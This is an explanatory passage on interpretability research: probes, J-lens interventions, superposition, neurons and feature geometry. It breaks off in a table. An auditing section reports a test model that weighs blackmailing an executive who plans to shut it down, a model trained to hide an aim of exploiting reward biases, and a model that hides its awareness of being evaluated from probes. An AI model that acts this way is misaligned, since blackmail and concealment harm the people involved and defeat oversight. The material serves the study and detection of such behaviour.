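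This second step is necessary because a probe can find information that the model does not use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) compared Othello models of several sizes. A one-layer model chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of larger models. However, the one-layer model did not use this information to choose its moves, while a four-layer model did.

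### What else could explain a good probe?

Before asking whether a model uses a direction, researchers need to rule out simpler explanations for the probe's accuracy. One standard control is to fit a probe to an untrained model, as in the Othello table. Another is to shuffle the labels, after which accuracy should fall to chance. Researchers can also try to predict the labels from superficial properties of the text alone.

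Nabi (August 2026) applied several of these controls in *Beyond Fixed Directions*. Earlier work had reported that one direction separates prompts that require reasoning from prompts that require recall. A training method called DiRL extracts such a direction once and keeps it fixed during reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good answers). Nabi tested whether the direction exists in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 28 layers and 1,024 dimensions, and whether it persists through such training.

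In a first comparison of mathematics problems with trivia questions, prompt length alone gave the right label 96.5% of the time. Nabi therefore assembled 400 length-matched prompts from four datasets, which reduced this figure to 65%. The difference-of-means direction still classified 99.75% of the prompts correctly at the best layer, while a probe with shuffled labels scored 49%. But a classifier using only the prompt's words reached 96%. The direction may therefore mostly separate mathematical vocabulary from trivia vocabulary, and Nabi does not claim to have found a general direction for reasoning.

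Nabi also argues that one dimension is enough, because the difference of means did as well as a "full" probe with 1,024 weights. But a linear probe for two groups also reduces each activation vector to a single number, w · h, so the comparison can't show whether other dimensions carry useful information.

To see how further training affects the directions, Nabi fitted them again in a public version of the model that had gone through reinforcement learning. The new probe was still 99.5% accurate, but the directions had changed substantially. The cosine between the old and new differences of means averaged only 0.45 across layers, with a low of 0.17 near layer 15.

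This is a good reason not to assume that a direction stays the same, but it doesn't show that the old one has stopped working. Random vectors in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so 0.45 is still a considerable overlap. Even within the original model, the probe and the difference of means had a cosine of only about 0.75 near layer 15, yet both separated the groups almost perfectly. Applying the old direction to the new activations is an easy way to check whether it still works.

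### Swapping and removing components

Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction by adding a vector, as in the Othello experiment, or by swapping two concepts. Suppose an activation vector contains 3 units of the J-lens vector for "spider" and 0.5 units of the one for "ant", among other components. A swap changes this to 0.5 units of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and leaves the rest unchanged.

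Gurnee and colleagues did this with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranks highly in the J-lens at the middle layers. After they swapped this concept for another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 such prompts, swapping the unspoken concept produced the answer matching the new concept in 70% of cases for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

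To check whether the "spider" vector simply contained some of the vector for "8", Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which the two swaps worked. Swapping the unspoken concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%, so the model was using "spider" before it had worked out the answer.

Another control tested whether J-lens directions matter more than other directions that carry the same concept. For 90 prompts, the team computed a difference-of-means vector for each unspoken concept and split it into a J-space part, which held about 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of cases, and swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the J-space part at its original value, the answer changed in 6% of cases. Most of the difference-of-means vector therefore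 had little effect of its own on the answer.

Whether the model uses a direction can also depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in languages such as Spanish, without naming the language, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When asked which language the passage was in, the model said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was equally readable in the J-lens in all three tasks. A successful intervention on one task therefore doesn't show that the model uses the direction on other tasks.

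How often a swap works also depends on the kind of concept. Swaps between countries gave the right answer in 42 of 48 trials, while swaps between number words never did. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or that its directions for them don't match the J-lens vectors.

Removing a direction requires a different control, because any damage to a model can change its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues controlled for this by removing the same directions from two models, Haiku 4.5 before and after training it to write short ethical reflections when interrupted mid-task. The training also made the model more honest in tasks without interruptions, and its average dishonesty score in reports about software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 J-lens directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the trained model's score to 0.22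 but left the original model's at 0.25, so general damage is unlikely to explain the increase.

### Which layers work best?

The first findings in language models included directions for the sentiment of film reviews in GPT-2 and Pythia, for truthfulness in LLaMA-2, and for the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of works in LLaMA-2 and Pythia (listed by Lee and colleagues). A 2025 study also found a direction for truthfulness in a newer model, Qwen 2.5. Such results do not always generalise, since other work from 2025 found linear representations for relations that are common in text, such as country and capital, but not for rare ones, such as company and chief executive.

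For sentiment, both probing and steering improve up to the middle layers and then get worse. Probes for place and time improve until about halfway through the model and then level off. But probing doesn't always work best in the middle layers. The Othello probes were most accurate at the second-to-last layer, and Nabi's prompts were almost perfectly separable at every layer.

The workspace paper offers a partial explanation. With the layers numbered from 0 to 100, J-lens readings were mostly noise until about layer 38, and from about layer 92 they mainly showed the next token. Intermediate results appeared in between, in the order the calculation required them. For "(4 + 17) × 2 + 7", 21 reached the top of the ranking around layer 71. About eight layers later 42 did, and the answer, 49, followed in the final layers. A direction for 21 would therefore be hard to find in the early layers, and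 steering with it near the end would be too late.

The early noise could be a weakness of the J-lens, but an experiment that didn't use the J-lens found a change at the same depth. Gurnee and colleagues fed the model a blend of two country names. In the early layers, the activation vector moved gradually from one country to the other as they changed the blend. From about layer 38, it switched abruptly from one to the other.

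The same direction can also have different effects at different depths. In one test, the model read a sentence about croissants and the Louvre, which hinted at France, and was asked to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the later layers tested made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it from the earlier layers barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country.

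### Using the J-lens to audit models

Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-lens to look for reasoning that models don't reveal in their output. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, its J-lens readings included "leverage" and "blackmail" (as "black"), but also "fake" and "fictional". The team then removed the directions for words that suggest a test. The model had said the scenario was a test in 71% of responses, and this fell to 3%, while blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Because the comparison was with the unaltered model, it doesn't show how much of the increase comes from general damage to the model. Removing the same number of unrelated directions would test this.

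The team also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in how its answers are scored and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 J-lens readings even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens did not show them. However, unlike a real auditor, the researchers knew which words to look for.

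In a further test, an AI auditor used J-lens readings of six conversations to assess 18 claims about what the model had represented internally. It did about as well as an auditor with natural-language autoencoders in four of the conversations, and worse in the other two. Natural-language autoencoders describe activations in sentences, which takes more compute. The comparison favours them because the correct answers came from a study that used them.

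Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the paper's core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In a contribution to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Nanda writes that he expects the J-lens to help generate hypotheses, but also to give many false positives and miss important things.

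*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, November 2026) reports less favourable results. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised that it was being evaluated, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The symbol gave them a label for every response, which earlier studies had lacked. They then tried to predict the symbol from the activations that preceded it, using ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring J-lens readings, and a model trained to answer questions about activations. None did consistently better than chance.

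The symbol mainly marked questions that look like exam questions. It appeared in 99.7% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but in only 5% of answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. This obvious cue should have made the task easier. But Donnelly and colleagues built all their tools on the original model, so that the tools could not simply learn what the symbol meant, and then applied them to the retrained one. If retraining rotated the relevant directions, as reinforcement learning did in Nabi's experiment, the tools may have measured the wrong directions.

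## How can a model hold more features than it has dimensions?

LLaMA-7B has 4,096 dimensions, so at most 4,096 feature directions can be at right angles to one another. Text mentions far more people, places and ideas than that. The model could represent only the most useful ones, or it could represent more by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Overlap causes interference. If the directions for "chess" and "Norway" have a cosine of 0.1, a text that activates "chess" with a strength of 1 also raises the projection onto the "Norway" direction by 0.1.

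Interference can stay small for two reasons. First, the number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. Second, most features are sparse, meaning they are absent from most texts, so two given features are rarely active together.

### Compressing features that are rarely active

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied a network small enough to examine completely. Its input x is a list of n feature strengths. Each strength is zero with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses this list into a shorter one with m entries, h = Wx, and then tries to rebuild it:

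x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature. Multiplying by Wᵀ projects h onto these directions, the bias b adds a constant to each projection, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. Training minimises the squared errors, weighted by each feature's importance.

Without the ReLU, the network stored the m most important features at right angles and ignored the rest, regardless of sparsity. With the ReLU, the arrangement depended on sparsity. Given five features of decreasing importance and two dimensions, the network stored only two features when all five were always active. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five in a pentagon.

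Sparsity matters because features that share a dimension can interfere when they are active together. Suppose two features share one dimension, with directions +1 and −1. If only the first is active, at 0.8, then h = 0.8. The projections are 0.8 and −0.8, and the ReLU turns the negative one into zero, so the network rebuilds the input perfectly. If the second is also active, at 0.5, then h = 0.3 and the network returns 0.3 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.5.

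Let p be the probability that a feature is active. For two equally important features and no bias in the opposite arrangement, the average squared errors are:

opposite directions: p²/3
one feature stored, the other dropped: p/3 − p²/4

At p = 0.1, storing both gives an error of 0.003 and dropping one gives 0.031. At p = 1, storing both gives 0.33 and dropping one gives 0.08. The two errors are equal at p = 4/7, or about 0.57. If one feature is a tenth as important as the other, it is worth storing only when p is below about 0.16. The best arrangement therefore changes abruptly as sparsity or importance varies. *Toy Models* reported the same change in trained networks and calls it a phase change.

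### Reading the pentagon

The pentagon has five unit vectors, 72 degrees apart. The cosine is 0.31 between neighbours and −0.81 between features that are not neighbours. A bias of −0.31 is just enough to cancel the interference from one neighbour. The network then returns these values when the active features have a strength of 1:

| Active features | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
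|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, its projection is 1, and the bias reduces it to 0.69. Its neighbours get 0.31 − 0.31 = 0 and the other two get negative numbers, so no inactive feature is read as active. Trained networks compensate for this reduction by making the vectors longer. With a length of 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, a single feature at full strength has an output of about 1.

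When features 1 and 3 are both active, each gets 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, which the ReLU sets to zero. Feature 2 lies between them and gets 0.31 from each, so its output is 0.62 − 0.31 = 0.31 even though it is absent. A better decoder would not help, because vectors 1 and 3 add up to a vector of length 0.62 that points exactly along vector 2. h is therefore the same as if feature 2 alone were active at 0.62.

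This mistake does little harm overall because it is rare. At 90% sparsity, exactly one feature is active in 33% of inputs, while exactly two features that are not neighbours are active in less than 4%.

Three features in two dimensions are easier to store. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) places them 120 degrees apart, so the cosine between any two is −0.5. When only one feature is active, it causes only negative interference, which the ReLU sets to zero. The model therefore recovers the feature exactly at any strength, without a bias.

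With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the toy network mostly formed small groups of this kind, with each group at right angles to the others. The team measured what fraction of a dimension each feature occupied by dividing its squared length by the sum of the squared projections of all features onto its direction. In a pentagon this is 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 2/5. The features clustered at this and similar fractions, including 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra. The researchers suspected that this regularity was at least partly specific to the toy model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a more recent analysis of the same network, describes an intermediate regime in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions but still leaves some out, even though all are equally important.

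### How many features fit?

Garg and colleagues worked out how many features a layer can hold if at most k of m features are active at once. They assume that the layer's activation vector h is the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by that feature's strength. They count a feature as linearly accessible if the dot product of h with a fixed probe vector gives the feature's strength to within a small error ε, whichever k or fewer features are active.

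Classical results in compressed sensing (the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements) show that about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough if any method of reading the features is allowed. One such method finds the feature strengths with the smallest total size that would produce h. Linear probes need more dimensions. Garg and colleagues proved that about k² log m are enough and that roughly (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary, with constants that depend on ε.

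The number of features therefore matters much less than how many are active together. Going from one million to two million features raises k² log m by 5%, while doubling k quadruples it. The gap between the two results also means a model could store features that no linear probe can read accurately. Adding a bias and an activation function to the probe, as in a single neuron, doesn't help much.

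In the proof that k² log m dimensions are enough, each feature's probe is its own unit vector, and every overlap between two vectors is below ε/k. The error from k active features with strengths of at most 1 is then at most ε. The bound grows with k² because overlaps between random vectors shrink only with the square root of the number of dimensions. Doubling k halves the allowed overlap, which takes four times as many dimensions.

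This guarantee covers the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. Usually some of it cancels. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives the typical interference as about √(k/d) for k active features in d dimensions, which is 0.07 for 20 active features in 4,096 dimensions.

Small angles between feature directions also don't always cause interference. Suppose a model adds (1, 0) to the activation vector when a text is about a cat and (0.6, 0.8) when it is happy. The cosine between these vectors is 0.6. But the probe (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with the cat vector and 0 with the happy vector, and the probe (0, 1.25) has a dot product of 0 with the cat vector and 1 with the happy vector, so both features can be read perfectly. Garg and colleagues emphasise that each representation vector must be nearly orthogonal to the probes for other features, but not necessarily to their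 representation vectors.

### Features that occur together

So far, we have assumed that features are active independently of each other. In real text, they often aren't. For example, "December" makes "Christmas" more likely. *Toy Models* also tested correlated features. Features that were always active together got orthogonal directions if there was room, and neighbouring directions if not. When there was very little room, the network merged them into a single direction. Features that were never active together got opposite directions, which is harmless because the ReLU removes negative interference.

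In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues show that interference between correlated features can even help. Suppose the vectors for "December" and "Christmas" each have a squared length of 2/3, and their dot product is 1/3. If both words are present, each projection is 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, the correct value, with the 1/3 coming from the other word. If only "December" is present, the projection for "Christmas" is 1/3 instead of 0, but a negative bias can suppress this error.

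The shorter vectors matter because many training methods use weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Storing d features with unit vectors requires a sum of about d. If the features are so strongly correlated that m dimensions capture nearly all their variation, a sum of about m is enough. Weight decay and a shortage of dimensions should therefore both favour placing related features close together.

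Prieto and colleagues tested this on 10,000 common words from Wikipedia articles. They trained the same kind of network as in *Toy Models* to compress and rebuild a list of which words appeared in a passage. With 200 dimensions, the words formed clear clusters such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared when the team added weight decay. A smaller experiment used 12 features with a circular pattern of correlations. The network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, arranged them in opposite pairs when it had between six and ten, and gave each its own dimension when it had twelve.

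These results explain why related features can lie close together in a language model, unlike the independent features in the original toy model. But the network only has to rebuild its input, whereas a language model has to compute with its features and predict the next word, so its training may produce different arrangements.

### Predicting errors from angles

If interference harms real models, they should make more mistakes when a task combines features with similar directions. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Concept Search* by predicting which combinations a model would get wrong. For each feature in a combination, they summed the absolute cosines between its direction and those of the other features. Their measure is the largest of these sums divided by the number of features. For two features, this is half the absolute cosine between their directions.

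They started with small transformers trained on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice". They averaged the activation vectors of each word over many commands and calculated the interference for every combination. The models were less accurate on combinations with more interference, and neither command length nor how often the words occurred together in training explained this.

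The team then gave language models two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, whose steps the model could answer separately. They took the vectors from the separate questions ("author of 1984" and "birth year of George Orwell"). The raw angles between these vectors mostly reflected the type of prompt, so the team subtracted the average activation vector of each group of similar prompts. They then sorted the questions into bins by interference. Bins with more interference tended to have lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.855 for Llama-3.2-3B. OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B showed similar patterns.

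Lu and colleagues also asked models for facts in different languages. They compared the activation vector of the English question with a subspace computed from 1,200 passages in the target language. Interference predicted errors for every language and model tested except Chinese on Qwen2.5-14B. They suggest that this model was trained on so much Chinese that it can recall facts in Chinese without combining a fact with a language.

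A correlation across bins looks stronger than one across individual questions, because averaging removes much of the variation. The predictions also weren't entirely independent of the combined questions, since the team used 10% of the data to choose the layer. More importantly, these experiments don't show that small angles cause the errors. Two questions with similar activation vectors may be hard to combine for another reason, such as confusingly similar subject matter. A more direct test would be to change the angle in a trained model and check whether its accuracy changes. As the cat example shows, a model could also learn to read two features separately even when the angle between them is small.

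### What do individual neurons represent?

Much of the early evidence for superposition came from neurons, which are the individual numbers inside a feed-forward layer after its nonlinear step. That step acts on each number separately, so rotating the vector of these numbers would change what the network computes. Neurons can therefore have a special status that entries of the residual stream lack. But many neurons seemed polysemantic, meaning they responded to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

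Superposition would explain why a neuron responds to several features, but so would other arrangements, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. In a layer with two neurons, for example, features along (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) are orthogonal, so there is no superposition, but each feature affects both neurons.

Nick Cammarata took part in the early research on image models and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. The best-known circuit seemed to store a car feature across neurons for dogs, but Cammarata writes that no later neuron reads that combination. The last layer of InceptionV1, the image model used in much of this work, had almost no interpretable neurons. After Cammarata retrained it with a better architecture but the same size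 and training data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to neurons that branch out from one meaning to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, which counted positive and negative activations separately, found that about 90% of neurons had one main job and another 7% had two related jobs. These shares depend on how many weak activations the audit includes and what counts as a single job, and Cammarata warns against relying on the exact number.

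In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, also at Goodfire, provide more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward networks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these networks to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. An AI judge given a written description of a neuron distinguished passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. However, random text is an easy comparison, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

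In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explanations of a model's behaviour need no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features. But a sparse set of neurons can still be very large. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. So a complete account of one prediction may be very long, even if every neuron is easy to describe.

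The results may also depend on which texts are used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), by testingthewaters, calls for tests on gibberish, prompts that try to bypass safety training, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. Such inputs matter for safety because they are the most likely to cause unexpected behaviour.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what activates each neuron and used the J-lens to read what it contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a password-cracking program and for a question about the Gospels. The inputs have little in common, but the neuron contributes "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

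In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron that contributed one concept in some texts and an unrelated concept in others would not count, so this doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have only one meaning. The J-lens could also miss a second concept that has no single-token name.

### Superposition in the residual stream

Superposition can occur in the residual stream even if neurons are readable, and readable neurons may make it more likely. A neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Each layer of the original transformer had four times as many neurons as the stream had dimensions, so the neurons' vectors could not all be orthogonal. If most of these neurons have distinct meanings, the stream must represent those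 meanings with overlapping directions.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects compression in the residual stream, where the need is much greater, but not among the neurons of the MLP (another name for the feed-forward layer). Linsefors thinks superposition everywhere would cause too much noise, and that correcting the resulting errors would probably not be worthwhile.

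*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes how the narrow stream can also create connections that serve no purpose. When one component writes to the stream and a later one reads from it, the dot product of their vectors determines how strongly they are connected, so vectors that overlap by accident can produce a strong connection. Anthropic researchers had already found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Even with a perfect list of the model's features, someone reading its weights could mistake such a connection for part of its reasoning.

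Models may also correct some interference. To compute with overlapping features, a model has to suppress small errors before they build up, which means treating feature directions differently from others. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) tests for this by nudging activation vectors in different directions, measuring how later layers respond, and summarising the response with an exponent. An exponent of 2 would allow at most as many special directions as there are dimensions, so superposition predicts a higher value. The study reports evidence of such correction, and argues that its exponent probably underestimates the true value because its feature directions are only approximate. Neurons that each detect one feature and ignore weak signals could do the correcting, so this evidence is compatible with the claim that neurons are readable.

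The neuron studies also don't determine whether a feature such as sentiment has a direction. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent related concepts. A direction in the residual stream could likewise combine the contributions of many individually interpretable neurons.

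## Which features form circles, curves or other shapes?

Some features take several numbers to describe, so projecting onto a single direction does not fully capture them. The days of the week lie on a circle and numbers on a helix, each within a small subspace. The character count a model keeps to decide where to break lines follows a less regular curve. Some small recurrent networks use a vector's length to encode information that would normally be in its direction. How far each case departs from the linear representation hypothesis depends on whether the feature still has its own subspace. Whether the model uses the shape in its computation is a separate question.

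### Circles for days and months

Some features with two coordinates can be split into two separate features. Location, for example, splits into latitude and longitude, which vary more or less independently. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. The coordinates of a point on a circle depend on each other however the circle is rotated. If the circle has radius 1 and the point's horizontal coordinate is 0.6, its vertical coordinate must be 0.8 or −0.8.

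To search for irreducible features, the team grouped the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity. They then rebuilt activation vectors from one group at a time and scored the resulting clouds of points. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, days ranked 9th, years of the 20th century 15th and months 28th, and each formed a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The radius of the GPT-2 circles varied with the feature's intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone. This fits Olah's description of each day as a ray from the centre. The team doesn't know why the search found so few other interpretable shapes.

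They then tested whether models use the circles, with questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 143 of 144 questions about months and 29 of 49 about days. Mistral 7B got 125 right about months and 31 about days, while GPT-2 got only 10 and 8, although it has circles too. In the two better models, they fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's token to a point on a circle. They moved this point to a different day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the scores towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation vector did. The plane therefore contains nearly all the information about the starting day that the later layers need.

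### Adding without going round the circle

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It doesn't use rotation, an obvious alternative in which finding the day two days after Monday would mean rotating by two sevenths of a turn.

The team located this step in the feed-forward sublayer of layer 18, at the last token of the question. The circle appears at the token that names the month, but probes could not reliably find one at the last token until layers 22–25, after the model had combined the inputs. To read the intermediate result, they copied the activations in a learned subspace from a question about months into an ordinary sum such as "a+b=". The model then gave the predicted total, or that total plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and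 never gave a month. Totals of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but their copied activations produced different numbers.

Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in that layer, perform most of the computation. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86%. The model uses the same neurons for calculations with months, weekdays and hours. They represent the total on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 rather than 7 or 12.

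This result is compatible with the earlier swaps, which showed that a model takes the starting day from the circle but didn't show how it gets from that day to the answer. Feucht and colleagues studied only forward steps in one model, so other models, or questions like "four months before July", may involve rotation.

### What lies between Monday and Tuesday?

A circle also suggests that the points between two days have meanings, such as Monday evening. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this idea, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

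They reproduced the shifts, but clock times rotated a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44–60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size along the difference between early and late times, which lies outside the circle's plane, changed it by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day almost entirely in directions outside that plane.

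When a sentence was uncertain between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations also stayed near the ray of one of the days rather than filling the gap between them. When the sentence gave both days equal weight, the activations were 21–27% closer to the centre than when it specified one day. This also fits Olah's account, in which a weaker version of a feature is a shorter vector.

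When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation around the circle in equal steps at layer 2, the model's output barely changed near each day's position and changed quickly in between. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, had seen smooth changes, but they intervened close to the output, where little computation remains. Part of the stepwise pattern comes from the output scores of the weekday names. Days are also discrete, so this result doesn't rule out continuous variation in a feature such as colour.

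### Helices for numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent the numbers from 0 to 99. They found that a line and four circles, with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100, describe the activation for a number a well:

h(a) ≈ a × v + sum over T of [cos(2πa/T) × p(T) + sin(2πa/T) × q(T)]

Here v and all the p(T) and q(T) are fixed vectors. A line combined with one circle gives an ordinary helix, like a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with several circles a generalised helix, and it occupies at most nine dimensions. The numbers 27 and 37 share a point on the circle with period 10 because both end in 7, but they differ along the line and on the circle with period 100.

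Such circles let a model add numbers by adding their angles. On the circle with period 10, 27 is at seven tenths of a turn and 38 is at eight tenths. These add up to one and a half turns, which is the position for 5, the last digit of 65. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9–14 copy the two numbers' helices to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14–18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19–27 convert it into scores for the answer.

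To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with the fitted helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21. Using the real activation raised it by 8.34, using the nine directions along which activations vary most raised it by 6.13, and using a polynomial curve of the same size raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. However, the nine directions did better than the helix for multiplying by 1.5 (6.65 against 5.16) and for integer division by 5 (5.24 against 4.55), so the helix doesn't capture everything the model represents about numbers.

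Other tasks may not need the circles. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad et al., 2026) studies how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct determines which number is larger. The model's number representations are curved, but it mostly uses linear representations to compare numbers, even when there are three. Finding a helix therefore doesn't tell us which part of it a particular computation uses.

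### Curves that count characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku computes with a curve when it continues text with a fixed line width. To put line breaks in the right places, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains, even though its input consists of tokens of different lengths. As the count increases, the model's representation of it moves along a curve that bends through several dimensions, and different dictionary features are active along different stretches of the curve. A bent curve can keep neighbouring counts close together and distant ones apart without very long vectors.

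Attention heads transform this curve to estimate how many characters are left in the line. The model represents this estimate and the length of the next word in orthogonal directions, so a linear decision boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. The researchers confirmed this account by intervening on the activations.

Mathematicians call a curve or smooth surface of this kind a manifold. A representation manifold is one along which the value of a feature varies. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, ask what distances on it mean. They assume that for nearby values of a feature, the cosine similarity between their representations falls as the distance d between the values grows. Close to d = 0, we can write this as

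cosine ≈ 1 − c × d²

for some constant c. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2 × cosine, so the distance between the representations is about √(2c) × d. Each small step in the feature's value therefore produces a step of proportional length along the manifold. Adding up the steps gives their theorem: shortest paths along the manifold correspond to shortest paths between the feature's values, with the same lengths up to a choice of unit.

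Suppose the months lie on a circle of radius 1. The straight-line distance from January is 1.41 to April and 2 to July, although July is twice as far away in time. The distances along the circle are 1.57 and 3.14, which match the 1:2 ratio in time. However, the theorem requires a feature whose values vary continuously. If the arcs between months are as empty as those Gupta and colleagues found between days, the path along the circle passes through points that don't represent anything. Park and colleagues' work on the final layer showed that cosines also depend on the choice of coordinates.

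### When length replaces direction

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found a more radical exception in gated recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and store everything they have read in a single vector. They trained networks of different sizes to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols. Even the smallest network repeated 95% of the sequences perfectly.

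A network could store a sequence by reserving a separate subspace for each position. The smallest networks instead multiply each token's vector by a factor that depends on its position, then add all the vectors in the same space. A decimal number works in a similar way. To store the digits 3, 7 and 2, we can add 3, 0.7 and 0.02 to get 3.72. Changing the middle digit to 4 means subtracting 0.7 and adding 0.4. Any linear function of 3.72 depends on all three digits, so we have to remove the first digit before we can read the middle one.

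The team tested three explanations by trying to change a stored token in the way each one implies. The table gives the share of attempts after which the network produced exactly the intended sequence:

| Size of state vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
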